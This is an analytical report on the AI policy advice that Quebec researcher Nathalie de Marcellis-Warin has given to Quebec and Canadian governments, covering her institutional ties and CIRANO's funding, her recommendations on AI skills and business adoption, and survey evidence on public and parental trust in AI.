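# Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin's AI policy recommendations to Quebec and Canadian governments

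## Who is Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin, and how does her advice reach governments?

Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin is a Quebec researcher in risk management who advises governments on artificial intelligence. She works at Polytechnique Montréal, an engineering university, where she holds a full professorship in the mathematics and industrial engineering department. Since 1 September 2026 she has also been chief executive of IVADO, a consortium of five Quebec universities for AI research and training. She spent the ten years before that running CIRANO, the Centre interuniversitaire de recherche en analyse des organisations, a non-profit research centre in Montreal that produces economic studies for governments and companies. Most of her published advice on AI dates from her time at CIRANO. It deals with skills, business adoption, public trust and regulation.

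She came to AI late, after years of research on risk. She holds a master's degree in applied mathematics from Aix-Marseille University and a doctorate in management science from the École normale supérieure de Cachan, according to her official IVADO profile, *Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin*. CIRANO's biography, *Nathalie De Marcellis-Warin*, written before she left the organisation, adds that the doctorate specialised in risk management and insurance. She joined CIRANO as a postdoctoral researcher in 2000 and became vice-president in 2008 and president in 2016. The earliest entries in Polytechnique Montréal's list of her publications, *De Marcellis-Warin, Nathalie*, are about hospital accidents and trucks carrying hazardous materials, and the first journal article with "artificial intelligence" in its title dates from 2021. By then she had contributed to the Montréal Declaration for Responsible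 AI, a 2018 statement of ethical principles.

Her other main affiliation is Obvia, the International Observatory on the Societal Impacts of AI and Digital Technologies, a publicly funded Quebec research network that she helped create. The CIRANO biography lists her as Obvia's scientific director for measurement tools, monitoring and surveys, a role that in practice means studying what people think of AI and how they use it. IVADO's newer profile mentions only her part in founding the network, so she may have left the post. The same profile lists her as a member of Quebec's Commission on Ethics in Science and Technology, an advisory body.

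### Risk perception and social acceptability

Risk perception and social acceptability are recurring concepts in her work. Risk perception is a person's judgement of how likely, serious and controllable a risk is, and it can differ considerably from the measured risk. Social acceptability is a community's collective judgement of whether a technology or project is legitimate and appropriate in its context. People can see a large risk in something and still accept it because they expect a benefit or trust whoever is in charge.

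Her longest-running attempt to measure all this is the CIRANO Barometer, a survey of about 1,000 Quebecers that began in 2011. For the latest edition, *Baromètre CIRANO 2025*, de Marcellis-Warin and Peignier (2025) surveyed 1,004 people online between 25 and 28 August 2025. Respondents rated the risk they saw in 57 issues and projects, from food prices to immigration, and their trust in the government to manage each one. For 22 of the 57, the survey also covered perceived benefits and acceptability. De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier then tested which of these judgements were statistically associated with support for a project.

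On mining, for example, about 72% of respondents thought Quebec should make more of its mineral resources to support the economy. Their support depended mainly on the economic benefits they expected, and less on their trust in the government to manage mining. This suggests that a minister may win over more people with a believable account of what they stand to gain than with reassurance about oversight. However, a single survey can show that two opinions go together, but not that changing one would change the other.

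Quebec's government was already discussing the social acceptability of AI before it asked for her help. *Encadrement de l'intelligence artificielle (IA)* (2023), a statement from the office of the minister of economy, innovation and energy, quotes the digital minister, Éric Caire, as saying that the province's strategy for AI in public administration treated social acceptability as a key factor. The statement doesn't show whether the strategy's drafters took the idea from her or from the wider literature, but she was offering expertise that the government already thought it needed.

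### What CIRANO is, and who pays for it

CIRANO is a network of more than 200 researchers, most of them at Quebec universities, with a small permanent staff. Its stated mission is to help its partners make strategic decisions by supplying them with university research. According to CIRANO's *Rapport annuel 2023-2024* (2024), 30 of those partners sit on its board: 12 universities and university bodies, 14 organisations in a "corporate" group and 4 from government.

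The government members are Quebec's finance ministry, its economy ministry, the federal industry department and the City of Montreal. The corporate group includes public bodies (the Bank of Canada, the utility Hydro-Québec and Quebec's financial regulator, the Autorité des marchés financiers) as well as companies (National Bank, BMO, Bell Canada and the insurers Intact and Manulife). Several of these organisations have a direct interest in how governments regulate AI.

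In the year to May 2024, CIRANO took in $4.54 million (Canadian). This included $2.91 million from research grants and contracts, a $1 million operating grant from Quebec, and $360,000 in membership fees. Government research grants made up 37.5% of revenue and the operating grant another 22%, so governments supplied about 60%, not counting any contracts they paid for. Some of that money was federal. Transport Canada had agreed to pay up to $2.6 million over five years for a project on trade and transport data. But Quebec is the main backer, and in April 2026 de Marcellis-Warin announced in CIRANO's *Programmation de recherche 2026-2027* (2026) that Quebec and CIRANO had renewed their partnership for three years.

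For a decade, the government she advises was also the largest supporter of the centre she ran. That support gives the ministries some say over which questions researchers study, and a centre that depends on renewals has a reason to keep its criticism polite, though this doesn't make the advice wrong.

A scientific committee at CIRANO reviews project proposals before work starts and reports before their release. Its members include outside professors, but all those listed for 2026 are also CIRANO researchers, and de Marcellis-Warin sat on the committee as chief executive. CIRANO set up the committee under her leadership, according to its *Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin will conclude this summer ten years of leadership* (2026). The committee's review is therefore internal quality control rather than independent peer review.

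The other safeguard is a disclaimer in the 2025 Barometer that its ideas and opinions are the sole responsibility of the authors and do not represent the positions of CIRANO or its partners. The disclaimer leaves researchers free to say unwelcome things, and also means that nobody can cite a CIRANO report as the view of the ministries and banks on its board.

The Barometer thanks CIRANO's partners for comments on the draft questionnaire, so organisations with a stake in the answers had a chance to comment on the questions. Even so, provincial funding does not appear to have stopped de Marcellis-Warin from publishing results unflattering to the province. In 2025, 81% of respondents saw a large or very large risk in overcrowded emergency rooms and 78% in food prices, and the Barometer's opening summary reports low confidence in the government's ability to manage such problems.

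### Two governments to advise

Canada's constitution does not assign AI to either level of government. Provinces control education, the delivery of health care, the professions, most labour law, and property and civil rights, a category that covers contracts and much of consumer protection. The federal government controls criminal law, interprovincial and international trade, banking and telecommunications. Both levels regulate privacy, and Quebec has its own privacy law for private companies. Quebec would therefore be the government to act on a recommendation about AI in schools, while either government or both could make rules for AI products sold across the country.

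By April 2023, Quebec had a 2021–2026 strategy for AI in its own administration and had earmarked $217.2 million for AI measures within its five-year innovation plan. *Témoignages, numéro 108* (2024), from the House of Commons industry committee (Comité permanent de l'industrie et de la technologie), shows that members were still working through Bill C-27 in February 2024. The bill, which contained a proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, never passed.

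### The channels

Commissioned research is the most substantial channel for her advice. The CIRANO biography credits her with more than 40 reports for governments and other organisations. CIRANO produces its project reports under either its research agreement with Quebec or a contract with another partner. In November 2022, the centre released a comparison of AI "ecosystems" in which she and three colleagues looked for good practice in training and in moving knowledge out of universities. CIRANO's list of her projects names each team but not the client, so an outsider can't easily tell which ministry, if any, requested each one. The 2026–27 programme includes another study she directs, which uses workshops and a questionnaire to examine how well Quebec's professionals understand generative AI and what they use it for.

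She has also written policy chapters. The main one is a 2022 chapter on AI knowledge and skills in the book series *Le Québec économique*. She is its sole author and had no client or partner organisation for it, so it is one of the better guides to her own views.

The Barometer, by contrast, mostly reports what worries people and leaves governments to decide what to do. The survey has run eight times in fifteen years, with gaps of about three years before the 2016, 2021 and 2025 editions, although the CIRANO biography describes it as annual. Those gaps matter because AI changes quickly. The in-depth chapters of the 2025 edition cover the economy, social issues, and natural resources and energy. De Marcellis-Warin has studied opinion on AI specifically through separate surveys with Obvia.

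Her most direct route to ministers began on 27 April 2023, when Quebec's economy minister, Pierre Fitzgibbon, gave the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec (the Quebec Innovation Council) a mandate to run a collective reflection on governing AI. The announcement named her as one of four people who would lead expert groups. She co-led the discussions on work and employment with Éric Gingras, president of the Centrale des syndicats du Québec, a trade union federation (CIRANO, 2024). Many of the meetings took place at CIRANO. On 16 February 2024, after the Council delivered its final report, the co-leaders discussed recommendations and priorities with Fitzgibbon and the deputy minister for digital affairs.

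Three weeks earlier, she had moderated a panel with the same minister on employment, innovation and the economy at the launch of Obvia's second phase, according to CIRANO's *Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin led a panel with Minister Fitzgibbon* (2024). Few academics meet an economy minister twice in a month. Such access is much easier to document than influence.

This list leaves out legislatures, an obvious channel for advice. She has testified in Ottawa, but not about AI. CIRANO's *Participation of Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin in the work of the Standing Committee* (2025) describes her appearance before the House of Commons science and research committee, which was studying research funding and private investment. She asked for stable public money for research, pointed to Canada's low private spending on research and development, and stressed the essential role of networks such as CIRANO, which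 employs her.

She has had several opportunities to speak to legislators about AI. The House industry committee held hearings on Bill C-27 and opened an AI study in March 2026. The House ethics committee has been studying the challenges of AI and its regulation under a motion of September 2025, and the Senate has published an interim committee report on the subject. No brief or testimony on AI under her name or CIRANO's turned up in any of these proceedings or at Quebec's National Assembly. This is weak evidence that none exists, especially for the Senate and the National Assembly, whose records still need a proper search by name. In the records found so far, her advice on AI has gone to ministers and their officials, not to the legislators who vote on bills.

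### Whose recommendation is it?

Her advice reaches governments through so many channels that it is easy to credit her with things she never said. This report treats a recommendation as hers if she signed the text containing it, alone or with co-authors. That includes the 2022 skills chapter and a 2025 *Revue économique* article on risk-based regulation of AI, which she wrote with Frédéric Marty and Thierry Warin.

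Proposals from the 2023 consultation are those of the participants who made them, even where de Marcellis-Warin chaired the discussion. The documents can make this unclear. The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Dossier thématique no 5* (2024), for example, comes from a group on democracy, the environment and culture that she did not lead. It opens with a report in which the group's co-leaders present the members' proposed solutions and put them in context. A co-leader's name on such a report shows that the co-leader helped write up the proposals, and perhaps found them acceptable, but not that he or she would have made each of them.

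Publications by institutions she belongs to are the institutions' own. For example, IVADO's release *Gouvernance de l'IA en entreprise* (3 December 2026) presents a paper on AI for company boards. The paper recommends AI literacy among directors, updated risk management and clear political direction. IVADO also complains in the release that Canada's rules remain fragmented, without clear national standards. Much of this resembles her own advice, and she had been running IVADO for three months. But the release names the panel behind the paper and the editorial committee that approved it, and she is on neither, nor is she quoted.

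## What does she recommend on skills, work and business adoption?

In *Rehausser le niveau de connaissances et de compétences en IA* ("Raising the level of AI knowledge and skills"), de Marcellis-Warin (2022) argued that Quebec employers should train their existing staff instead of relying on recruitment alone. No client commissioned this chapter of *Le Québec économique*, but it draws on two commissioned projects. One was for the Conseil interprofessionnel du Québec, which brings together the province's professional orders. The other was for the AI promotion body Forum IA Québec and a Montreal higher-education hub for AI, which has an obvious interest in more AI courses. She wrote the chapter before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so she mostly had in mind AI that a firm builds or buys for a specific task.

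### Why hiring is not enough

Her diagnosis starts from two international surveys. In 2018 IBM asked more than 5,000 executives about AI, and 63% named the limited availability of skilled people as the main obstacle to success. In a Deloitte survey published in 2020, 68% of Canadian firms preferred to replace employees with new talent, while only 11% wanted to train the staff they had. The share that wanted to train staff was 19% in the United States and Australia, 24% in Britain and 26% in Germany.

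De Marcellis-Warin argued that relying only on hiring is unrealistic when the whole economy is short of skilled people. A firm that hires a data scientist usually leaves another firm with a vacancy. Recruits' skills also become obsolete, after about five years on average according to the AI specialists she consulted. Her argument holds up well without the IBM and Deloitte surveys, whose reliability is uncertain because both companies sell AI services and she gives no details of the Canadian sample.

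She also thinks managers misjudge AI in both directions. Some are drawn in by the hype and don't realise that their firm lacks the data or the staff. Others could improve their business with AI but don't know that the application exists. Although she wants more firms to adopt AI, she added that most of the time companies mainly need data analysis, which requires neither an AI system nor a very expensive investment.

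### What a firm needs before it can use AI

Her worked example is predictive maintenance, in which a factory uses AI to service its machines before they break down. The factory first needs structured databases that record past breakdowns and each machine's operating conditions. Engineers use this data to train an algorithm to detect the signs that tend to come before a failure. Sensors then monitor the machines in real time, and when the warning signs reappear, the algorithm helps the firm choose the best time for maintenance.

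A firm without that history can't get past the first step, because even if it bought the sensors and software, the algorithm would have no past failures to learn from and couldn't tell a dangerous vibration from a harmless one. If the firm's only records are paper logs and a technician's memory, somebody has to turn them into usable data first. De Marcellis-Warin concludes that such a firm doesn't yet have the digital maturity to use AI.

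Besides good data, the firm needs to find, train or hire someone who understands smart sensors and predictive algorithms. It should weigh these costs against the savings from fewer breakdowns and fewer maintenance workers. (Elsewhere in the chapter she calls for support for people whose jobs disappear, but none of her proposals deals with them.) Finally, somebody has to maintain the AI system. She cites Khomh, who reported in 2021 that many joint projects between firms and research teams stop at the prototype, partly because nobody inside the firm has the expertise to keep the system running.

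### Her proposals

De Marcellis-Warin's broadest proposal is basic AI literacy for the whole population, which she put ahead of any specialised courses. She took her definition of AI literacy from the researchers Long and Magerko, who describe it as the ability to evaluate AI critically, communicate and work with it effectively, and use it as a tool at home, online and at work. She reasoned that people who know roughly what AI is can judge whether they need AI skills in their job and choose suitable training.

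She wanted executives and managers to get training or advice that would at least teach them to ask the right questions before starting a project. She also proposed putting managers in touch with counterparts in other sectors who had already adopted AI, and continuing those conversations after the course ended, especially for people who run small and medium-sized firms. She took part in a group of about twenty people on AI in management, whose members often mentioned a need for "translators" who know enough about AI to explain to a decision-maker, without jargon, what it would do for the organisation.

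She recommends that colleges and universities design tailored courses with employers. Workers told her they had no time for a full programme on top of a job, but thought they could manage short courses if they could practise on their own work and get recognition for what they learned. Large employers were already turning to private online education companies because they found public institutions slow and had no way to tell them what they needed. Small firms often couldn't spare staff to attend any training.

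Her last proposal is to recognise skills that people pick up on the job or teach themselves. Companies such as IBM, Deloitte and Google run internal academies, but workers who leave have trouble proving to their next employer what they learned there. De Marcellis-Warin suggested certificates to validate these skills, and pointed to Ontario's campaign to promote microcredentials, which are certificates for short courses.

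These recommendations are all sensible but mostly vague, and a minister could agree with every one without having to do anything. The chapter gives no budget or deadline for any of them and names no ministry responsible. On tailored courses, she wrote only that it would be useful to look into offering them in Quebec as well. She addressed employers and educators more than governments.

### How good was her evidence?

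To show that people would take up training, she cited the 2018 CIRANO Barometer, writing that 61% of workers were ready to train in new technologies and AI. CIRANO's original release, *Intelligence artificielle* (2018), gives the 61% as the share of Quebecers in general. The pollsters questioned a representative sample of 1,013 Quebecers between 5 and 10 April 2018. Such a sample includes people who don't work, so the share among workers could be higher or lower. Willingness to train is also a poor guide to enrolment, as her own interviews about lack of time suggest.

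In the same survey, 53% of respondents expected AI to cause many job losses, but only 17% thought they could lose their own job to it. That figure was 27% among skilled tradespeople and manual workers and 11% among university graduates. 54% wanted the government to support employees who might be laid off because of new technology, 47% wanted it to prioritize protecting personal data, and 34% wanted it to fund companies to train their staff. Her chapter, by contrast, covers training at length and mentions people who lose their jobs only in passing.

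Her other main source was a survey of "professionals", a legal category in Quebec that covers the members of 46 regulated orders, including nurses, engineers and lawyers. For *Les pratiques numériques des professionnels au Québec*, de Marcellis-Warin and Mondin (2021) held workshops and interviews with more than 50 people between October 2020 and January 2021. From November 2020 to mid-February 2021, they also ran an online questionnaire, which the orders forwarded to their members. It was completed by 3,052 people, or 0.75% of the province's 407,773 professionals, against a target of 8%.

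The two researchers acknowledged this, describing the sample as non-representative, and weighted the answers by order and region. But weighting can't correct for who chooses to answer a 15-to-20-minute questionnaire about digital technology, and respondents were probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues. De Marcellis-Warin quoted the survey in her 2022 chapter, reporting for example that 41% of respondents said they were taking professional training to acquire new skills, but she left out the participation rate.

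The findings are still useful for identifying obstacles. De Marcellis-Warin and Mondin reported that AI was "vague and distant" for most professionals, and that 28% didn't know whether their organisation used AI tools to help with decisions. Participants complained that neither their degrees nor their continuing education taught them the basics. They also described problems that training would not solve. Technology was expensive, and 38% worried about becoming dependent on suppliers. In professions that bill by the hour, a tool that saves time also cuts income. One participant said that as long as people worked by the hour, pure productivity gains would not be welcome. The 2022 chapter doesn't address this incentive.

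### The 2023 group on work and employment

The following year she heard from a much wider range of people when she and the union leader Éric Gingras led the work and employment group in the consultation on governing AI. The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Les impacts de l'intelligence artificielle sur le travail et l'emploi* records the group's discussions in workshop notes, notes from a smaller discussion group and slides from a public forum. The consulting firm Aviseo helped write both sets of notes. The dossier contains no report signed by the co-leads, so its suggestions are the participants' alone.

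The dossier lists 26 people whom the organisers consulted in workshops, discussion groups or individual interviews. They included officials from three union organisations, the province's main employers' council and its federation of chambers of commerce. Others came from Ubisoft, the paper company Cascades, universities and community groups. The main workshop took place at CIRANO on 26 June 2023. Participants first discussed the opportunities and risks of AI at work, then split into three groups to suggest what Quebec should do.

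Much of what they said about training matches the 2022 chapter. They thought that many managers of small firms lacked the training to understand AI, and they wanted better recognition of existing skills. But they asked for more from the state than she had. They called for:

- a national continuing-education policy, with AI training from primary school onwards
- a register of AI skills, to show which ones Quebec has, which it lacks and which carry over between occupations
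- a single information desk on AI for organisations, building on an existing website, Vitrine IA Québec.

One participant thought tax credits might be needed to get people to keep training throughout their careers. The notes also include a warning against leaving AI training to the big technology companies, whose own interests would influence it.

Participants made suggestions on labour law that do not appear in her chapter. They agreed that the government should modernise labour law and keep reviewing it as the technology changes. They wanted limits on how far employers may monitor staff, a right to work in French with AI systems, and continued access to a person in essential services that have moved online. They also wanted clearer rules on who is liable when an AI system is involved in a decision. Other ideas were a list of prohibited uses, an ethics certification for AI systems and, if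 necessary, penalties.

Some participants feared that an overly rigid framework would discourage small firms from using AI at all, and one complained that privacy rules had already raised costs for entrepreneurs who wanted to set up in Quebec. Others were more worried about workers. They described employers who bring in consultants and impose a system without asking the staff, which can make the job more alienating, particularly where there is no union. One expert wanted a law requiring employers to tell employees what data they collect about them. Each speaker in the smaller discussion appears in the notes only as "an expert", so it's impossible to match these positions to the unions or the employers.

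The two sides were partly talking about different rules. Certifying an AI system could cost a small firm a lot, whereas telling employees that software is monitoring them costs very little. A government could therefore require disclosure from everyone and keep the expensive obligations for riskier uses. One expert made a similar case, arguing that uniform rules wouldn't work and that the state should adapt its measures to each sector and help organisations carry them out. The group didn't settle the question, and the dossier doesn't show which side de Marcellis-Warin favoured.

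### Are 5% or 96% of jobs at risk?

During the smaller discussion, one expert cited a study by the International Labour Organization (ILO) that found only 5% of jobs at risk. Another replied that a study by OpenAI put the figure as high as 96%. The dossier gives no title, date or definition for either study, and neither number should be read as a forecast of job losses. In 2023, the ILO published an analysis of the "potential effects" of generative AI on jobs. OpenAI's best-known paper on the subject, from the same year, dealt with exposure, meaning whether a language model could greatly speed up some of the tasks in a job. If the experts meant these studies, the two figures measured different things. Almost every office job includes some task that AI can speed up, but far fewer consist mainly of such tasks.

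Quebec's figures vary for the same reason. In *L'exposition potentielle des professions à l'intelligence artificielle au Québec en 2024*, published by the province's statistics institute, Cloutier-Villeneuve (2026) found that about 59% of workers, or 2.7 million people, were in occupations highly exposed to AI. AI is likely to complement the work of about half of them (30% of all workers) and might eventually do the tasks of the rest (29%). The exposure index is based on the content of occupations and doesn't measure what has happened to anyone's job.

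Migneault, Braham and colleagues (2025), in *Répercussions de l'automatisation et de l'IA sur la main-d'œuvre au Québec*, used a narrower test, counting people as vulnerable only if their occupation had a high risk of automation, by robots or AI, and offered few quick routes into safer work. By that test, about 810,000 people, or 18% of the workforce, were vulnerable.

### Her advice against newer evidence

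Cloutier-Villeneuve found that 86% of workers with a university degree are in highly exposed occupations, compared with about a third of those with a high-school diploma or less. Yet Migneault and colleagues classed only 8% of graduates aged 25 and over as vulnerable, against 27% of adults over 25 without a diploma, because graduates have skills they can take to another occupation. These findings support de Marcellis-Warin's case for training people who already have jobs, and Migneault and colleagues recommend that governments do more of it. The findings also suggest that training money should go first to people with little schooling. De Marcellis-Warin noted in 2022 that less educated, older, Indigenous and rural workers get less training, but she mainly proposed online courses and set no order of priority.

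The best recent evidence on how Quebec workers experience AI is a survey of 4,595 union members from the second half of 2025. Eleven union organisations and a team of researchers ran it under Obvia's auspices. De Marcellis-Warin did not co-author it. The sample is not random; 68% of respondents are women, and the public sector, health and education are the most heavily represented. According to Obvia's summary, *L'IA et le travail au Québec* (2026), nearly 60% of respondents used AI at work at least occasionally, mostly generative AI.

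Part of her argument about digital maturity is now out of date, because an employee can use a chatbot to draft a letter even if the firm has no structured data. Her argument still seems right for AI in a company's core processes. Few organisations had officially built AI into their work, and most people used it for peripheral tasks. In early 2025, only 12% of Quebec firms planned to use AI to produce goods or deliver services in the coming year, according to Migneault and colleagues.

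The survey also bears out her complaint about training, of which Obvia's researchers found almost none. But the effects of AI on the job were more mixed than a chapter about the conditions for successful adoption would lead one to expect:

| Effect reported by workers | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity (regular AI users) | 44% | 26% |
| Workload | 42% | 17% |
| Stress | 28% | 27% |

Having a choice about using AI seems to matter. The roughly 20% of respondents who had to work with AI were the ones who reported more work and more stress. They also tended to have less schooling and to work in industrial and technical jobs, so the lack of choice may not be the only cause. Only 12% of respondents agreed that employees had been consulted before AI was introduced.

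Obvia researchers, including the three who wrote that summary, had already described the same problem. In a brief to Quebec's labour ministry, *Consultation sur la transformation des milieux de travail par le numérique*, Lévesque, Garneau and colleagues (2025) concluded from the research literature that employers' main strategy towards unions on AI was avoidance. They also warned that workers could lose skills as machines take over part of their expertise, which makes recognising what people have learned on the job more urgent and more difficult.

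De Marcellis-Warin did not sign that brief. Her 2022 proposals don't give workers a say in which systems their employers adopt, although she and Mondin had reported in 2021 that professionals should be involved from the start in choosing new technology.

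## What does she say governments must do to earn public trust?

De Marcellis-Warin advises governments to show people how they could benefit from AI, to deal with their worries before introducing it, and to explain it through people they already trust. The fullest version of this advice is in *Intelligence artificielle en milieu scolaire* (De Marcellis-Warin and Mondin, 2025), a study of AI in schools. Quebec's education ministry commissioned the study, which sets out a general model of why people accept or reject a technology and then reports what 3,264 parents said.

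### The four factors

The model's basic rule is that people accept a technology if they think it will do more good than harm. Their sources of information and their trust in the people and organisations involved affect how they make that comparison.

Suppose a school wants software that flags pupils who are falling behind. One parent may accept some risk of a data leak to get a struggling child help sooner, while another may think a leak so serious that no benefit could make up for it. Neither can inspect the software, so both have to decide whether to believe the school. A false story can affect their decision by frightening them, and de Marcellis-Warin and Mondin point out that bad information can also make people too optimistic about real risks.

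They call trust the keystone of social acceptability. Transparency normally strengthens trust, but they argue that this can fail when people have none to begin with. A parent who distrusts the ministry has little reason to believe its account of how it uses pupils' data, and may see the openness as a trick. Strict safeguards have the same problem, because they are promises from an institution the parent already doubts.

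This is plausible, but trust came second to expected benefits in de Marcellis-Warin and Peignier's mining results. The odds of wanting more mining were 3.6 times as high among people who saw clear benefits as among those who saw few or none. For people who trusted the government to manage mining, compared with those who didn't, the figure was 2.1. (The model also used people's general opinion of mining to predict whether they wanted more of it, which is close to predicting support from support, so neither figure is very precise.)

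On all 57 issues in the 2025 Barometer, people who saw more risk tended to trust the government less. Distrust may make people see more risk, or a frightening risk may reduce their trust.

Other researchers study similar factors. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI to examine how perceived benefits and concerns shape acceptance in fields from healthcare to security. They compared the fields instead of pooling them, which is a good reason not to assume that parents' views on tutoring software tell us much about, for example, public views on AI in policing.

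### What the parents said

The parents answered an online questionnaire between October and December 2024. Most were positive about AI in schools, with 65.3% scoring in the top third of the benefit scale. They cared most about spotting pupils in difficulty early and helping pupils with disabilities or learning problems, and less about live help with homework.

On a similar scale, 32.8% of parents saw a high risk, 61.2% a medium one and 5.9% a low one. The questionnaire listed seven risks, including leaked data, mistaken analyses of a child's progress and career guidance that ignores what the child wants. Two of the seven were that AI would harm teachers' contact with pupils and that it would reduce teachers' autonomy and professional judgement. About a quarter of parents thought each of these two was certain to happen.

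The benefit and risk scores aren't directly comparable, because parents rated how likely and how serious each risk was, but only how important each benefit was. A parent could think early help for struggling pupils is very important and still doubt that software will provide it. The 65.3% is therefore better evidence of what parents would value than of what they expect.

Parents trusted teachers most with school data and government institutions least. For data security, 77.6% trusted teachers, 74.4% schools and 65.9% government institutions. For openness about how the data is used, the figures were 78%, 69.2% and 53%. The study's charts show that more than half of parents trusted government institutions on every question, although its opening summary reports very little trust in them.

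Finally, parents considered two hypothetical tools: a personalised tutoring app for pupils, and a dashboard that helps teachers with daily tasks and looks for learning problems in the class. They said whether they agreed with the use of each tool after reading a description, again after reading about its benefits, and again after reading about the safeguards.

| Answer | Tutoring app, first | Tutoring app, last | Dashboard, first | Dashboard, last |
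|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, without reservations | 24.9% | 37.2% | 25.6% | 41.4% |
| Yes, with reservations | 54.8% | 44.4% | 50.9% | 38.5% |
| No | 16.8% | 15.0% | 18.8% | 15.9% |
| Don't know | 3.5% | 3.4% | 4.7% | 4.3% |

The extra information mainly reassured people who had already said yes, and opposition fell by only two or three percentage points. The method may partly explain this reassurance, because every parent read the same favourable material in the same order, and people who are asked the same question three times can guess how their answer is supposed to change. The study has no comparison group, and its tables leave out the middle answer, so it's impossible to tell whether the benefits or the safeguards had more effect.

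The best support in the study for her argument about trust comes from the 356 parents (10.9%) who said no every time, to both tools. Of the 258 parents who trusted nobody with school data, 241 (93%) were in this group, compared with about 4% of all the other parents. Another possible explanation is that some parents may have been annoyed by the whole questionnaire and ticked "no" throughout, which would put them in both categories.

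### Her advice on informing and involving parents

De Marcellis-Warin and Mondin want schools that introduce AI to inform parents and take their concerns into account. They see an alliance between parents, teachers and schools as the main way to build trust. When parents have questions about education, 73% turn to teachers and 58.9% use parents' meetings, while 38.2% turn to the ministry and 19.5% to social media. A teacher who shows parents the tool at a meeting would therefore probably build more trust than a ministry advertising campaign.

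But teachers can only reassure parents about software they believe in themselves. If the software takes decisions away from teachers, the ministry will lose its best messengers and confirm one of the parents' main fears. I think the most useful conclusion a minister could draw from the study, though it doesn't spell this out, is that protecting teachers' judgement is also a way to earn parents' trust.

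Parents also need to understand better what they are agreeing to. In the survey, 83.1% said they shared little or no personal data, which de Marcellis-Warin and Mondin consider inconsistent with the constant data-sharing of ordinary digital life. Parents who underestimate how much data they share at home may well underestimate how much is shared at school. The obvious remedy is to state plainly what a tool collects, who sees the data and how long they keep it.

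The advice on the committed opponents is the weakest part. De Marcellis-Warin and Mondin call for considerable investment in communication and awareness to win these parents over, although information about benefits and safeguards had just failed to persuade them. If the parents distrust the institutions, the model predicts that more messages from those institutions won't work. It would make more sense to find out what the parents object to, and perhaps let them keep their children's data out of the system.

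### What survives the sampling problem

The parents were not a representative sample. Four parents' organisations circulated the questionnaire through their networks. To get more responses, the ministry mentioned it in December 2024 in a message to school administrators and in an internal message. Nobody knows how many parents saw the link. The 3,264 responses don't solve the problem, because a large group of volunteers can be as unrepresentative as a small one. The study describes itself as exploratory, but its summary often switches from "respondents" to "the parents of Quebec".

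The exact percentages therefore shouldn't guide policy. The 10.9% could be too low or too high. Committed opponents were more common among parents with only primary or secondary schooling and among those outside Montreal and Quebec City, and such parents may be harder to reach through associations. But people who strongly dislike AI have more reason to fill in a questionnaire about it. The respondents were probably not mainly activists, since only 16.4% said they consulted parents' associations about education.

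The finding that parents trust teachers more than government is more reliable, because the same people rated both. Only a sample with many parents who trust the ministry more than their child's teacher would reverse it. Recruitment alone probably doesn't explain why "yes, with reservations" was the most common first answer for both tools. I would keep the finding that some parents won't change their minds after reading reassuring material, but without estimating how many.

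### What the Barometer adds about government

AI is not one of the 57 issues in the 2025 Barometer, so the survey has no figure for trust in government to manage it. The questionnaire did include questions on generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code. Respondents said how familiar they were with it and reacted to 11 statements, for example that it worried them or that they could lose their job because of it. The report's chapters don't cover the answers, which came from a representative sample in August 2025 and would have been a good check on the parents' study.

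The closest substitutes are online privacy, cyberattacks and internet-connected devices. The annexes of the 2025 edition make it possible to follow the first two back to 2018, and include the 2021 results:

| | 2018 | 2021 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See a large or very large risk to online privacy | 55% | 58% | 57% | 56% |
| Trust government to manage it | 10% | 14% | 13% | 15% |
| See a large or very large risk of cyberattacks | 48% | 60% | 57% | 55% |
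| Trust government to manage it | 10% | 13% | 12% | 14% |

Trust has been low for years and has risen only slightly since 2018. Connected devices worry people much less. In 2025, 26% saw a large or very large risk in them, and 65% favoured their use. But de Marcellis-Warin and Peignier warn that people have limited trust in several technologies they see as moderately risky, so one unexpected incident could turn opinion against those technologies. The same could easily happen with AI.

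Although 66% of parents trust government institutions to keep school data secure, only 15% of Quebecers trust the government on online privacy. Part of the gap comes from how the questions were asked. Parents had to choose yes or no, whereas the Barometer offered five levels of trust, and the 15% leaves out another 28% who trusted the government "moderately". Even if all of these had said yes, the total would be only 43%, so the rest of the gap must come from the subject, the people who answered, or both. School records may feel safer than the internet in general. A minister shouldn't rely on either number alone as a measure of trust in government on AI.

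The government's poor record with digital services has probably weakened public trust. The botched 2023 launch of SAAQclic, the online service of Quebec's automobile insurance board, left thousands of people unable to get essential services. A public inquiry was holding hearings on the launch during the 2025 survey, and de Marcellis-Warin and Peignier name SAAQclic among the events that had shaken public confidence. The share of respondents who named the management of public projects among their main worries for Quebec rose from 9% in 2022 to 16% in 2025. Her recommendations concentrate on communication, but a government with this record also has to show that it can run a working digital service.

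In the Barometer, 62% of respondents trusted independent experts such as researchers and doctors as a source of information, while 32% trusted government publications and websites. Experts may therefore be better placed to do the explaining, but only 20% of respondents consulted them a lot, so they would have to appear where people already get their news, mostly on television and websites.

### Worried, but using it

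*Balancing risks and benefits* (Kouloukoui, De Marcellis-Warin and Warin, 2025) combined surveys of 1,013 people in 2018 and 1,000 in 2021 with a computer analysis of about 7.5 million posts on X from the same period. The surveys found widespread concern about AI, including its effects on privacy (87%), the dehumanisation of services (86%) and job losses (82%). The posts also showed ethical worries and unease about algorithms. The researchers concluded that governments need collaborative policies, a culture of responsibility and rules for emerging digital threats.

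The high percentages should be treated with some caution because other published figures differ. In its release on its 2018 survey, which had the same number of respondents, CIRANO reported that 53% expected AI to cause many job losses. The paper also puts acceptance of connected devices at 23%, whereas the Barometer had 65% in favour in 2018 and 70% in 2021. Different ways of grouping the answers could explain both gaps. The 23%, for instance, may count only people who were "very favourable". The posts on X can't show which figures are right, since the people who write them are not a representative sample of the public, and the posts are better evidence of which subjects come up than of how many people hold an opinion.

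All this material also predates ChatGPT. NETendances, Université Laval's long-running survey of digital habits, offers a more recent check that is independent of her own surveys. Université Laval's *Intelligence artificielle générative* (2026) reports that 52% of Quebec internet users had tried generative AI by October 2025, up from 33% a year earlier. Among users, the share who used it every week rose from 38% to 54%.

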